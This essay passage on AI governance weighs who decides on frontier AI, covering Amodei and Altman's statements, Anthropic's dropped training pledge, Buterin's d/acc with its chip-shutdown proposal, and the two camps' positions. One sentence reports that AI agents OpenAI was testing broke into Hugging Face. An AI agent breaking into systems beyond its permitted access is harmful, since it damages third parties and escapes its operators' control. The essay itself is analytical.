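The heads of the frontier companies need separate treatment because they borrow arguments from both camps and, unlike either camp, already make the decisions.

In November 2025 Amodei told Anderson Cooper of CBS that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always wanted regulation (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Cooper then asked who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei said. In February 2026 he told an Indian podcaster that power in the industry had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). But he and his colleagues chose to leave OpenAI and to raise money, though luck certainly affected which founders came out on top.

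Amodei's critics call all this "safety theater". In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he replies that people can already check some of what Anthropic says, and that only time will settle the rest. He told a podcaster that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest". That is only partly convincing, because businesses supplied about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and he had told *Fortune* a month earlier that "businesses value trust and reliability". A reputation for caution helps Anthropic sell software to banks, though it is harder to see how warning them that the software may one day kill everyone helps sales.

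Whether Amodei gave away any power in 2026 is a better test of his discomfort, and he gave away some. Anthropic donated $20 million to a group that campaigns for stronger AI laws, and Amodei asked the Senate's leader in person for such a law. In October the company let six people from METR work inside it with access much like an employee's. It gave up any right to veto what they publish, though it can still insist on narrow redactions.

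Amodei has kept control over the largest questions. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, its founders retained 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. This may protect the company's caution from impatient shareholders, but it also makes the founders very hard to outvote, even though Amodei is uneasy about a few people deciding. In February, *Time* magazine reported, the company also dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its officials argued that stopping alone would do no good while competitors carried on. Even if they were right, the episode supports Amodei's own case for regulation, because Anthropic wrote the promise, judged its own compliance and then removed it, and no outsider could object at any stage.

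Altman has given more answers than Amodei about who should decide. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI planned to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, because if he were an outsider, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. The election never took place. In June 2023 he told a Bloomberg conference that people shouldn't trust any one person with AI, and that it was important that his board could fire him. The board fired him that November, and he returned within days.

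OpenAI said in 2023 that people around the world should democratically decide on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but that it didn't yet know how to design a process for this. None of its trials of such a process since then has dealt with whether to build the next model.

Altman's remark that the world should accept some bad things for the sake of AI's benefits deserves a fairer hearing than it usually gets. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, yet hardly anyone wants to ban cars. Every useful technology hurts someone, and delay also does harm, since some patients die before a cure arrives. OpenAI has long argued that releasing models step by step gives society time to adapt, and that people can't make good decisions about a technology they have never seen. But legislatures, not car makers, decide how much danger drivers may impose on everyone else, and they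 can change the rules. AI companies set that limit themselves, and the public sees a model only after the company has decided to release it.

Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, in the same week as Aguirre's statement. They spoke alongside Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, hosts most of the world's open models. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The speakers asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Six days later their companies signed the voluntary White House accord. Trump had already refused an international deal, so the accord was arguably the only one on offer, though OpenAI and Anthropic had been planning their own private regulator since July, well before Trump's speech.

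### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Some people reject both camps' answers. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in a November 2023 essay, *My techno-optimism*. The *d* stands for defensive, decentralised or differential. Buterin shares the accelerationists' love of technology but put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent. He wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and to leave no one in charge overall. His examples include air filters and ultraviolet lamps that stop epidemics without a lockdown, software whose security anyone can verify, and systems in which ordinary users add corrections to misleading posts.

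His reason is political. He thinks people need a strong authority to keep order when attack is easy but can do without one when defence is easy, so anyone who fears both a rogue AI and a government that controls everything should want better defences. He also ran nine Twitter polls asking his followers whether they would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by one group, with a different group in each poll. They chose the delay in all nine. His followers don't represent any wider group, but many work in cryptocurrency and would not normally vote for slower technology.

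Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor a policy similar to Buterin's, but unlike him, they see no need to plan for a machine that could take over the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue against trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because everyone would then depend on a few systems, and one failure could affect everyone. They would rather spend on resilience, so that society can absorb mistakes.

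However, defence is hard to separate from attack in the case that matters most. A model that finds software flaws helps both the company that wants to repair them and the thief who wants to exploit them, so somebody has to decide who gets it first. Defences also need funding. Clean air in a school benefits every family in town, so no single family has much reason to pay for it, and a market will supply too little. In practice, a few rich donors like Buterin would choose which defences to build.

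Buterin accepts that air filters also won't stop a superintelligence. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he added two measures in case AI advanced very fast. One was legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI, and the other was a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the three bodies could not exempt anyone they favoured from a shutdown.

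This design addresses a problem that neither camp has solved, since a licensing agency can favour some companies over others and a free market has no way to halt AI development. It would still let three unelected institutions make a very large decision, and every chip maker and major government would have to agree to it beforehand.

Buterin is also one of the few people with financial ties to both camps. In 2014 he took a fellowship from Peter Thiel, who paid young people to leave university and start something. In 2021 he gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million on paper, by far the largest gift it has received. He fits the critics' description of a single network better than almost anyone, but he has used his position to argue that no single group should control AI.

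### What neither camp would put to a vote

Although the two camps insult each other, they agree on several points. Both say that a handful of companies shouldn't control AI, and each believes the other's policy would lead to that. Both want AI that cures diseases. Aguirre's statement ends by praising "controllable AI tools that drive scientific discovery", and Andreessen would object only to the word "controllable". Both also claim public support, the accelerationists because people use AI and the safety advocates because people tell pollsters they fear it.

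They differ on who should have the last word.

| Decision | Accelerationists' answer | Safety advocates' answer | Who decided in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to try to build superintelligence | Any company that can raise the money | Nobody, until scientists and the public both agree | Each company |
| Whether to release a powerful new model | The company, and then its customers | A licensing authority | Each company, with voluntary government review |
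| Whether to let people download it | The company | The same authority | Each company |

Accelerationists want decisions about AI to be made much as they are now. They are therefore defending the existing distribution of power, despite what they say about little tech, while safety advocates are asking for a change.

Neither camp would let a majority overrule it on the question it cares about most. Polls show majorities for slowing AI down, but Andreessen dismisses them. He treats building AI as a freedom, like publishing a book, that people shouldn't need their neighbours' permission to exercise. The Statement on Superintelligence gives the public more power, but only to block superintelligence. Its ban would stay in place even if nine in ten voters wanted superintelligence, as long as scientists were still divided about its safety.

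Democracies don't let voters decide everything, so neither position is undemocratic merely for limiting what they can decide. The safety advocates' version is easier to defend, because publishing a book doesn't expose strangers to a risk of death, as building AI might. A ban could do great harm if it deprived people of a cure, but voters would still be alive to lift it, as long as the scientists' veto didn't become permanent.

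Both camps' programmes would also give outsiders no say in how their money is spent. Coefficient Giving's staff choose which dangers researchers are paid to study, and the partners at Andreessen Horowitz choose which start-ups to fund. These choices do the most to determine which questions about AI people will be working on in five years, though most people would defend a donor's or an investor's right to make them.
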